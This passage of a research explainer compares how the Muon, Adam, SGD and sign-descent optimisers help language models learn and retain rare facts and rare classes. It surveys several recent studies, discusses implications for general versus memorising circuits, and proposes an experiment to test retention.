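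A second version of the network, with a different kind of feed-forward layer, gives better evidence that Muon particularly helps with rare facts. Muon after 5,000 steps and Adam after 10,000 were again close for people with 96 or 24 samples, but for the people with the fewest samples, Muon reached 51% and Adam 24%.

Muon's benefit also came mainly from the weights that earlier research identifies as storing facts. In the first network, accuracy on the rarest people was 95% when Muon trained the feed-forward layers and the output-value weights of the attention heads, and Adam trained the query-key weights. With the two optimisers swapped, accuracy was 29%.

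In *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to training over many steps. Under gradient descent, the loss on each fact is again inversely proportional to the product of its frequency and the training time. Under Muon, the loss falls exponentially and at nearly the same rate for every fact. They also showed that sign descent could match Muon if it were given the directions that represent the facts in advance, but those directions aren't known in practice.

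Completely equal updates may not be ideal, however. *HTMuon* (2026) deliberately makes Muon's updates less equal across directions to improve training.

### Is rarity really why Adam does better?

Later studies disagree about how much of Adam's overall advantage comes from rare classes. In *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025), Yadav, Xie and Li simplified a small transformer in stages. They froze most of its weights, removed attention, and finally gave every token the same embedding, so that the model could learn only how common each word is. Sign descent kept its advantage over SGD at every stage, and also when each step used the whole dataset. They proved that sign descent learns this simplest model faster than gradient descent, but note that theory still can't explain why Adam itself does better in the same setting.

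*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) most directly challenges the view that rare classes explain Adam's advantage over SGD. It compares the optimisers on text, images, molecules and DNA. On DNA, where the model predicts one of five symbols and the common ones appear about equally often, SGD still ended with a loss about 11% higher than Adam's, a gap that rare classes can't explain.

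They also repeated the experiment by Kunstner and colleagues with a vision transformer and uneven ImageNet classes. With a more modern design and a limit on the length of the gradient, the gap in loss between SGD and Adam shrank from 0.183 to 0.012. On ImageNet-21K, whose class sizes are also very uneven, SGD's final loss was about 12% lower than Adam's. These are average losses, so they don't directly measure how well SGD learned the rare classes. But rare classes make up a large part of such data, so SGD could hardly have matched Adam on average if it had barely learned them.

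In most of their experiments, SGD did better with small minibatches and Adam with large ones. One possible reason is that Adam can't fully make up for a class's rarity when most minibatches contain no examples of it. That can't be the only reason, because the same shift occurred when the task was to predict a property of molecules, which involves no classes.

Common tokens can also limit SGD's learning rate, as the two-class example suggests. Glentis, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training*, found that common tokens get much larger gradients in a language model's output layer, which helps make SGD unstable at high learning rates. They limited the gradient for each token and the size of the update to each layer. In a one-billion-parameter model, SGD could then use a learning rate of 300 instead of 0.5, and its loss fell from 57% above Adam's to about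 3.5% above. Both limits were necessary, so common tokens were only part of the problem.

To get this result, it may be enough to stop common words from forcing down the learning rate for everything else. Rare words don't need to get updates as large as those of common words.

### What this means for counting reinforcement

The number of exposures alone doesn't determine what a model learns. In the experiment with invented people, two models trained on the same dataset for the same number of steps reached 26% and 98% accuracy on the rarest people. The earlier comparison of 4-bit and 16-bit training showed a similar but smaller difference.

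For Pope's formation claim, the total push on a circuit again matters more than the number of updates, and the optimiser can change that push. An optimiser like Muon might weaken the advantage of general circuits. Suppose 100 examples push the weights in one shared direction, and each also pushes equally hard in a private direction. Gradient descent moves the weights 100 times as far in the shared direction as in any private one. If the directions are perpendicular in the way Muon's decomposition requires, Muon moves the weights equally far in each. The shared direction still helps more examples, but it no longer grows faster. If this happens in real networks, Muon should make it easier for memorising circuits to compete with general ones early in training. The experiments on rare facts fit this prediction but don't test it, because no general circuit could replace the memorised answers in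 them.

### Learning faster or remembering longer

In all these experiments, the models kept training on the rare items while the researchers measured progress. The results therefore show how quickly a model learns and are only indirect evidence of how long it remembers.

A larger update for each rare exposure should help a memory withstand weight decay, because the retention law depends on the learning rate multiplied by the frequency. But an optimiser that enlarges small gradients can also enlarge the harmful ones that a word receives once it stops appearing, as AdamW did for the tokens missing from Han and colleagues' Korean text.

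SGD's small updates may overwrite less of what a model already knows than Adam's do, although the model also learns less. Glentis and colleagues found that a model with 130 million parameters ended about 40 times closer to its starting weights when trained with ordinary SGD than with Adam.

Researchers could test retention directly by training one model with each optimiser until both know the same rare facts equally well, then removing those facts from the data and continuing training. Some copies of each model would keep their optimiser and others would switch. Better retention due to the first optimiser would mean that it stored the facts more durably, while better retention due to the second would mean that it did less damage to them.
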